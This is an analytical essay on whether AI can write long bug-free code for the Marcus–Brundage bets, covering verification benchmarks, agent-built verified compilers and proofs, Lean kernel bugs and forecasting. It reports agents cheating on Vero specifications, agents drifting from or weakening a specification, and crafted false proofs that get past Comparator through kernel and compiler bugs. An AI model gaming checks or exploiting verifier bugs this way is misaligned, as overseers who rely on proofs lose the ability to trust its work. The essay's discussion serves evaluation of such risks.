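*VeriContest* (2026) is the closest match to the coding item. It starts from programming contest problems written in ordinary language. The best of ten models wrote correct code for 97.51% of the problems, but the best scores were 57.16% for specifications, 13.82% for proofs and 6.76% for the whole task.

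| Benchmark | The AI writes | Best result | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench | Proof | 92.7% (AxDafny) | June 2026 |
| AutoSpec | Proof | 73.0% (Claude Opus 5.5) | November 2026 |
| Vero | Program and proof | 63% (GPT-5.5) | August 2026 |
| VeriContest | Specification, program and proof | 6.76% (best of ten models) | May 2026 |

The VeriContest score is probably well out of date. On AutoSpec, Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, scored only 3.8% with the same harness and tool-use limit as Opus 5.5. But contest problems are short, so even a perfect VeriContest score would not show that AI can prove a 10,000-line program correct.

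### The longest verified programs

Most of the work in a verified program goes into the proof. GPT-5.5's solutions in Vero had a median of 65 lines of program and 1,077 lines of proof, about 17 lines of proof per line of program. People wrote about 23 per line for seL4. At those rates, a 10,000-line program would need 170,000 to 230,000 lines of proof.

Two agent-written projects with published line counts are much smaller than that. *Lean for AI, AI for Lean* (de Moura, 2026), by Lean's chief architect, describes a small programming language that ten agents built in a weekend, with proofs that five optimizations preserve a program's meaning. De Moura wrote none of the code. The project has about 7,400 lines of Lean, including 52 theorems, so the program itself must be shorter. In the other project, an agent took 30 minutes to write an interpreter for the 47 basic instructions of the RISC-V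 processor family. It produced 1,859 lines of verified Rocq, which software then converted into 2,848 lines of C++. A judge who excludes converted code would count only the Rocq that is not proof.

Compilers are a harder test. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (February 2026), de Moura answered "Not yet" to the question of whether AI could prove Carlini's C compiler correct. People spent about three years of work on the verified C compiler CompCert, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026).

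By July, agents had built part of a verified compiler for a simpler language. Paradigm's *Formally Verifying a Compiler Using Automated Research* describes Solidus, a planned compiler for programs that run on the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. Its finished half translates the intermediate language Yul into Ethereum's machine code. The agents proved that the translated program gives the same outputs as the original for every input, apart from details like the fee for running it. They worked for more than 1,700 hours and cost about $150,000, well below the $1 million in the 2027 bet.

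No person read or wrote any of the code, but the specification kept changing during the work, and people still had to decide which changes were acceptable. Agents left to decide this tended to drift from the goal or make it easier. People also suggested a different proof strategy after the agents had spent days on one that did not work. Paradigm expected agents to no longer need such help by about the end of 2026.

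The Solidus theorem also shows how much a specification can leave out. It covers only the programs that the compiler produces, so a compiler that rejected everything would satisfy it. Paradigm uses ordinary tests to check that the compiler accepts valid programs. The theorem doesn't require efficiency either, and on Paradigm's tests the output is almost three times as long as that of the standard compiler. Code that is easy to prove correct is often less efficient. In five cases in Vero, agents replaced a complicated algorithm with a simpler, slower one that they could prove correct. The coding item does not mention speed, so a judge should accept such a program unless it is too slow for its purpose.

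### Bugs around verified code

Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, built the file-compression library lean-zip with Claude Code in about 660 sessions between February and April 2026, according to *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026). Its main theorem is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than about a gigabyte returns exactly the original data. This theorem doesn't guarantee that the program makes files smaller, since a program that merely copied the data would satisfy it too. But the project has other proofs about the compression method, and slides from Lean (2026) report that the program passed the test suite of zlib, the standard library it imitates.

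*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip. Its author removed the theorems and documentation to hide that the code was verified, then let a Claude agent attack it. Over 105 million fuzzing runs, the agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two bugs elsewhere.

One bug was in the part of lean-zip that opens ZIP archives, and nobody had proved anything about that part. A ZIP file lists the size of its contents, and lean-zip used that figure without checking it. When a 156-byte file listed a size of several billion gigabytes, the program tried to reserve that much memory and crashed.

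The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that manages memory while a program runs. The runtime adds 24 bytes to each request for this kind of memory. If the request is close to the largest number that fits into 64 bits, the sum wraps around to about 23. The runtime then reserves only about 23 bytes but lets the program write far more data than that. The bug affected every version of Lean.

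A judge would have to count the archive bug against the AI, since agents wrote that code and ordinary unzipping software handles the same file without crashing. The runtime bug is harder to blame on the agents, because a human programmer using Lean would have had it too. Both bugs were outside what the proofs covered, as were most of the bugs in CompCert and in the programs that Fonseca and colleagues studied.

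Bugs in the kernel are more worrying because they can allow a proof of something false. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous statement about whole numbers. The disproof exploited an error in how the kernel handled certain data types. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* reports that three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction, and that Lean's developers released a fix within an hour of Gopinathan's report.

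The usual defence against a dishonest proof is Comparator, a tool that checks whether the agent has changed the theorem or added its own assumptions. But the Collatz trick worked even with Comparator, according to the July release notes for Lean (2026). Nanoda, a separately written kernel, did not have the bug behind that trick, but Kumar showed that one proof could exploit both that bug and a different one in nanoda. The August release notes for Lean (2026) list another kernel bug that could get past Comparator unless the user also ran an external checker such as nanoda. GPT-5.6 Sol helped find an earlier bug, according to Lean (2026).

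The compiler can also cause Lean to accept a false proof if Lean relies on compiled code to evaluate part of the argument. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes an example. When asked for a piece of text at an impossibly distant position, Lean's logic gave an empty result, while the compiled code gave the whole text. That contradiction makes it possible to prove anything. But a careful reader would have noticed that Lean listed trust in the compiler among the proof's assumptions.

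Someone had to design each of these false proofs deliberately, so an agent is unlikely to produce one by accident, but agents sometimes cheat. Of the Vero specifications that GPT-5.5 failed to satisfy, Ye and colleagues rejected its work on 14% as cheating. A judge should therefore rerun the proof with at least two kernels, read the list of assumptions and reject any that involve the compiler.

### A bet on whether a false proof can deceive experts

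Two specialists in formal methods bet on this risk in 2026. One wins if, within a year, somebody publishes an AI-generated Lean proof that passes Comparator but is flawed, and the flaw takes at least 48 hours to discover even though at least two experienced Lean programmers examine and discuss the proof. The flaw can be a subtly wrong specification or a bug in Lean. The loser pays $256 to a charity of the winner's choice.

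The bettor who expects this has worked with formal methods for about eight years. He argues that AI companies have strong reasons to train models on Lean, because a computer can check every answer, and that models trained this way learn to cheat. He thinks their cheating will soon be subtle enough to get past experts at first.

His opponent, who writes software that inspects and modifies Lean, also expects more kernel bugs and more cheating, but thinks experts will spot the cheating sooner. Lean can export a proof as a plain data file that cannot run code, and experts can examine that file in many ways. A trick that gets past the kernel often causes an error somewhere else. The Collatz proof caused one as soon as Lean tried to convert the faulty definition back into source code, and anyone who reviewed the proof could tell it was a cheat.

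Even if the first bettor wins, a proof could still help the judges assess the coding item. They would have weeks rather than 48 hours to examine it, and could also test the program. Tests could catch wrong answers even if the proof were false, though a program with a false proof might still pass them. However, the bettors agree that length makes deception easier, and the largest AI-written proofs are now thousands of times as long as a proof that people can read closely.

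### Fermat's Last Theorem and the enormous theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In September 2026 Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* presented a complete version of the proof in Lean. Dozens of Claude agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher, Tianyi Peng. The Lean proof has 13 million lines and uses 29,500 intermediate theorems.

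The agents followed a published, simplified version of Wiles's argument. Peng's only mathematical contribution was to occasionally tell them which part to do next. In the early attempts, the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after Peng switched to a platform that maps how all the theorems depend on each other. Like the test suites in Carlini's project, the map gave each agent a clear next task.

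Lean accepted the proof with only its three standard assumptions, and a comparison tool confirmed that the theorem matched the one in Mathlib, the main public library of Lean mathematics. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a separate project to formalize the theorem, reviewed the result and called it an "extraordinary autoformalization achievement".

The classification of finite simple groups is longer still. A group is a mathematical description of symmetry, and the theorem lists all the finite simple groups, the basic ones from which all other finite groups are built. Its original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents, which wrote a Lean version in 24 days. The Lean version has 43.1 million lines, and Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification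 of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, count 2.05 million definitions, theorems and other declarations.

The work exposed mistakes in the published proof. Most were minor, but 34 differences from the literature were more notable and Axiom had to resolve them, about one for every 440 pages. The most important concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. According to 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), a step in a 1986 proof by Walter was false, and the group PSL₂(49) was a counterexample. Axiom consulted Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two of the experts behind the classification, and closed the gap with a new theorem. Mathematicians had relied on the faulty argument for 40 years, which shows that a proof assistant can find errors that expert readers miss.

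The classification of finite simple groups requires more trust in the specification than Fermat's theorem does. Anyone who knows what a power is can check the statement of Fermat's theorem. The classification's statement has to define 18 infinite families of groups and 26 exceptional ones, and the kernel does not check whether these definitions describe the groups that mathematicians mean.

### Whether a checked proof is bug-free code

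One can reasonably argue that these proofs already satisfy the coding item. A Lean proof is code, and the theorem is its specification. Fermat's theorem can be stated in one sentence of ordinary language, and the agents wrote 1,300 times as many lines as Marcus asked for. They built on Mathlib, but their own work is more than five times as long as Mathlib, so they did much more than glue libraries together. No one can offer comparable evidence that an ordinary program of 13 million lines is correct.

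The argument against is stronger. A finished proof has no behaviour that could depart from its specification. It takes no inputs, so it cannot fail on an unusual one, and nobody needs to run it again once the kernel has accepted it. Even its useless parts do no harm. About 7% of the Fermat proof, excluding routine lines, is left over from the failed early attempts, whereas similar leftovers in a payroll program could cause someone to be paid twice.

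Both wagers list the conversion of mathematical proofs as a separate task. If a formal proof counted as bug-free code, the coding task would add almost nothing to that one, and Brundage could claim two of the eight successes he needs for one piece of work. Marcus almost certainly did not intend that. Two or three famous proofs also would not show that AI does such work "reliably", because the companies chose which theorems to attempt and when to announce a result.

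The proofs are still relevant to the coding item because they weaken the argument that errors accumulate in a long program. Lean's kernel rejects a faulty step when the agent submits it, so the agents could write millions of lines without such errors building up. A 10,000-line program might need 230,000 lines of proof, which is less than 2% of the length of the Fermat proof. But mathematicians had agreed for centuries on a precise statement of Fermat's theorem, whereas the user of a new payroll program may not have decided what should happen when an employee leaves halfway through the month.

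## How the two wagers would be ruled on today

If the judges of the 2027 bet had to rule in December 2026, Marcus would almost certainly win, and the coding item would be only one of several reasons. The 2022 offer is closer, because AI can probably already do two of its five tasks and Musk would need three to win.

### What the bettors and others have said

Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, wrote on 2 September that, of the ten tasks, the number AI has solved "still looks to be approximately zero". He did not go through the tasks or mention the coding item. He criticised AI for making things up, which matters for the biographies and legal briefs, and for not writing at the level of a Pulitzer Prize.

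Marcus is not a neutral scorer, and he counted the tasks AI has solved, whereas the judges will count those that are technically feasible. Brundage could therefore still win a task that nobody has attempted. Marcus's count is also out of date on the mathematics task, because Axiom announced its formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups in October.

Marcus was responding to Musk, who had predicted two days earlier that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. If Musk is right, Brundage will win easily, since none of the ten tasks is physical. Marcus says he also offered Musk a million-dollar bet on this prediction and again got no reply.

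In 2025, Brundage made a forecast for the same date, which *2025 in AI predictions* quotes: "very roughly, something pretty clearly superhuman in most respects". This is much vaguer than the bet, but it fits the confidence his odds imply. He also expected AI capable of causing a very serious incident to arrive in 2025, a forecast that Jessica Taylor, who compiles the review every year, rated as likely false.

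Marcus did better. He had predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks by the end of 2025, and said he would not be shocked if AI reliably solved none. Taylor scored this as correct. Even if the commenter who credited Claude Opus 4.5 with the coding task was right, AI would have solved two tasks at most, and it would have taken five to prove Marcus wrong. Because his prediction left so much room for error, its success is weak evidence about who will win in 2027.

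### Whether coding agents prove the critics right

The title of Marcus's April 2026 piece, *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* (large language model), refers to Claude Code, a coding agent. He took Claude Code as proof that he had been right about how to build AI. For 25 years he has argued for neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with symbolic AI, meaning programs that follow explicit rules.

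His evidence was the leaked source code of Claude Code. It includes a 3,167-line file that is largely one big set of IF-THEN rules, with 486 branch points and rules nested up to 12 levels deep. Marcus concluded that Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic, not because of scaling, the practice of training ever larger networks on ever more data.

He is right that a coding agent is more than a neural network, because its harness is ordinary software and the choice of harness affects the results.

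But the harness does not explain most of the recent progress, because results also improved greatly when it stayed the same, as they did on AutoSpec between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 5.5. Those gains must have come mainly from the models, which may have improved through scaling, different training or both, but not through a better set of IF-THEN rules.

Marcus also defines symbolic AI very broadly. Nearly every program has IF-THEN rules, including payroll software from the 1970s, and he treats any model that runs code as relying on symbolic AI. By that standard, hardly any useful AI product could count against his view.

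Both wagers are about AI, not just neural networks, so a judge can't disqualify a coding agent for having a harness. Marcus would have trouble arguing for that anyway, since he has called Claude Code an advance in AI. Even if he is right about how to build a system that can do the task, he could still lose the item when somebody builds one.

Marcus's praise for Claude Code weakens his argument in the 2022 letter that seven years might be too short. If Claude Code has the combination that was missing, programmers were using it less than four years after the letter. However, Marcus considers that combination only the first of four steps he set out in 2020. The others concern knowledge, reasoning and models of the world. He also describes Claude Code as far from perfect.

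A reader who uses Claude Code replied that it still does not understand what it is doing, "neurosymbolic or not". Even if that is true, it is no reason to fail Claude Code on the coding item, which concerns only the program the AI delivers.

### Scoring the 2022 offer

Without a second bettor or judges, nobody can settle the 2022 offer, but anyone can still keep score.

AI can probably do the novel task. The 2022 wording, as given in Manifold's *By 2029, will any AI be able to read a novel*, requires reliable answers about plot, character, conflicts and motivations, but the novel need not be new. A trader pointed out that a chatbot trained on study guides and term papers could explain why Lady Macbeth washes her hands. That would not help in the 2027 bet, which requires new novels and bars the AI from reading reviews. In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus gave AI a 99% chance of doing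 the novel task before 2030.

The task on mathematical proofs also looks within reach, since few published proofs are harder than the two that agents formalized this autumn. But Marcus wrote "arbitrary", so a careful scorer would want results on papers drawn at random. Metaculus forecasters gave this task a 90% chance before agents had formalized either proof.

The film task is harder to rule on. Over perhaps two hours, the AI has to follow what people do and how they look while doing it, and vision was the main weakness of the models that Kelly and colleagues tested. But most films convey much of their plot through dialogue. A fair test would need questions that nobody could answer from the subtitles alone.

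Cooking is the task AI is furthest from doing, and so the one Musk could least rely on, although three years remain. The roboticist Rodney Brooks told Marcus that no humanoid robot in use is even close to 1% as productive as a person. A robot cook need not look human, but it has to work in a kitchen designed for people. Marcus had also predicted that household robots in 2026 would be "all demo and very little product".

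With novels and proofs, Musk would have two of the three tasks he needs. If no robot learns to cook in time, the third would have to be the film task or the coding task, so the coding task could decide the 2022 offer. A scorer who takes "bug-free" literally would probably reject the coding task, and the result would then depend on the film.

In January 2025, Metaculus forecasters put the chance that at least three of the five achievements would happen before 2030 at 96%. Musk would have needed three to win, but his chance was lower because since June 2024 Marcus has required one system to do all three. Claude might qualify for novels and proofs, since Claude agents wrote the Fermat proof and the same models can discuss a book. But the agents needed a special platform for the proof, and someone would have to decide whether Claude is the same system with and without it.

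### Ruling on the 2027 bet

On the coding item, a panel that required 20 successes out of 20 would have to rule against AI today, because nobody has shown such a result. GPT-6 Astra's 15 out of 17 on Zero2Repo is among the best evidence for AI. It supports a true success rate of at least about 67% at 95% confidence, but those programs passed hidden tests and did not go through the longer search for bugs that the coding item calls for. The judges could rule differently in a year, or now if they accept a lower standard.

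Even if they accepted the coding item, Brundage would still need seven of the other nine tasks. Three of those nine call for work of Pulitzer, Oscar and Nobel quality. If AI fails all three, it can complete at most seven of the ten, and Marcus wins.

| Prize-level tasks that AI completes | What it needs from the other seven tasks | If it also fails the coding item |
|---|---|---|
| None | Cannot reach eight | Marcus wins |
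| One | All seven | Marcus wins |
| Two | Six | It must complete all the remaining six |
| Three | Five | It must complete five of the remaining six |

By a rough calculation, a ruling against AI on the coding item would hurt Brundage's chances far more than a ruling in its favour would help them. Suppose AI has a 90% chance on each of the seven tasks below prize level, including the coding item, and a 30% chance on each prize-level task, and that the results are independent. Brundage then wins about 40% of the time. His chance rises to only 43% if the judges accept the coding item, but falls to 12% if they reject it.

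The prize-level tasks also explain why ten-to-one odds were so generous to Marcus. Even if AI were certain to complete all the other seven, Brundage would need at least one success among the three. For that to have the 10/11 probability at which he breaks even, each would need a chance x such that

1 − (1 − x)³ = 10/11, so that x ≈ 55%.

The chances are correlated, because an AI that writes a great screenplay can probably write a great novel too. That makes AI more likely to fail all three, so x would have to be higher still.

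Readers noticed this as soon as Marcus and Brundage published the terms. One argued that doing any of the three would show substantially more than general intelligence, since so few people can do such work, and thought Marcus had got a good deal. Another disagreed and thought the books and screenplays could be feasible.

The word "calibre" means that the books and screenplays do not have to win a prize. The judges could mix AI scripts with recent Oscar-nominated ones and ask experienced readers to rank them without knowing which are which. The book task has an extra difficulty because it covers non-fiction as well as fiction. The best non-fiction often depends on years of interviews and archive research, which an AI cannot easily do "with little or no human involvement".

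Brundage has a better case on scientific discovery. In January 2026, Planned Obsolescence predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year (*Hurtling through 2026*, 2026). By the summer, AI had proved dozens of theorems, and Planned Obsolescence judged that the prediction had failed, though on a closer look this was more ambiguous. There is no Nobel Prize for mathematics, so the judges would have to decide whether a great theorem is a "scientific" discovery and whether it shifts a paradigm. If they answer yes to both, AI may already have done enough for this task.

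The three remaining tasks are easier, but each has a complication. AI can write a fluent obituary, but the bet requires *New York Times* quality and no obvious fabrications. For legal briefs, a harness can look up every case in a database, which should prevent invented cases but wouldn't make the argument persuasive. The video game task covers "almost any" new game, so the judges would need a varied set of games released after the model's training.

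On 6 January 2025, a week after the bet began, 54 Metaculus forecasters gave Brundage a 17% chance of winning. That estimate is a poor guide to the odds now, because agents had not yet written any of the large programs or proofs described above. Progress in code and mathematics has also outpaced more recent forecasts. In January 2026, Planned Obsolescence predicted how long a software task AI could complete, and by early March the prediction looked clearly too low. Brundage's chance is therefore probably better than 17%, though Marcus should remain the favourite because of the books and screenplays.

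### What a win on the coding item would show

A win would show that AI can complete a long task, at least when it can check its own work. Researchers often measure this ability by time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that an AI completes half the time. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, estimates horizons from a standard set of tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering) puts the horizon on easily verified software tasks at around 20 times the horizon on METR's set. Its author had expected a factor of only about four and now considers one well above 100 plausible.

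These figures allow a rough conversion of the coding item into a time horizon. If a competent programmer writes 200 finished lines a day, 10,000 lines take ten weeks. If an AI is equally likely to fail in each week's worth of work and has a horizon of h weeks, it completes a task of t weeks with probability 0.5^(t/h). Twenty successes out of 20 support a success rate of at least 86%, and solving 0.5^(10/h) = 0.86 gives a horizon of about 46 weeks. Dividing by a factor of 20 gives a little over two weeks on tasks like METR's, and dividing by a factor of 100 gives less than half a week.

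The translation is crude, because agents do not fail at a constant rate and can undo many of their mistakes, but it shows how easily one could read too much into a win. An AI that handles most of a year's work on a program with a clear specification might go wrong within days on a job where it gets no feedback on its mistakes. Redwood Research adds that horizons on typical internal tasks at AI companies are even shorter than on METR's set.

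Nobody knows how wide this gap is outside software. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) ranks the difference between clean and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting general AI. The best attempts to measure it are odd experiments, such as simulated vending machines and a real café where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. The café's managers have no equivalent of 3,000 hidden tests to check whether a new supplier is reliable.

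Success at coding could still make success on other tasks more likely. Redwood Research notes that AI that is more useful for AI research speeds up further progress, and much of that research is writing software. This might help Brundage indirectly, but if AI became better at research in 2027, there would be little time for that to lead to better AI-written novels before the end of the year.

What a win would show also depends on how the AI learns what to build. A win from a written specification would mostly show that it can carry out a plan once other people have settled the difficult questions about what the program should do. If it worked instead from conversations with a shopkeeper who had never thought about refunds, it would have to discover those questions itself, which is closer to the messy work on which there is so little evidence.
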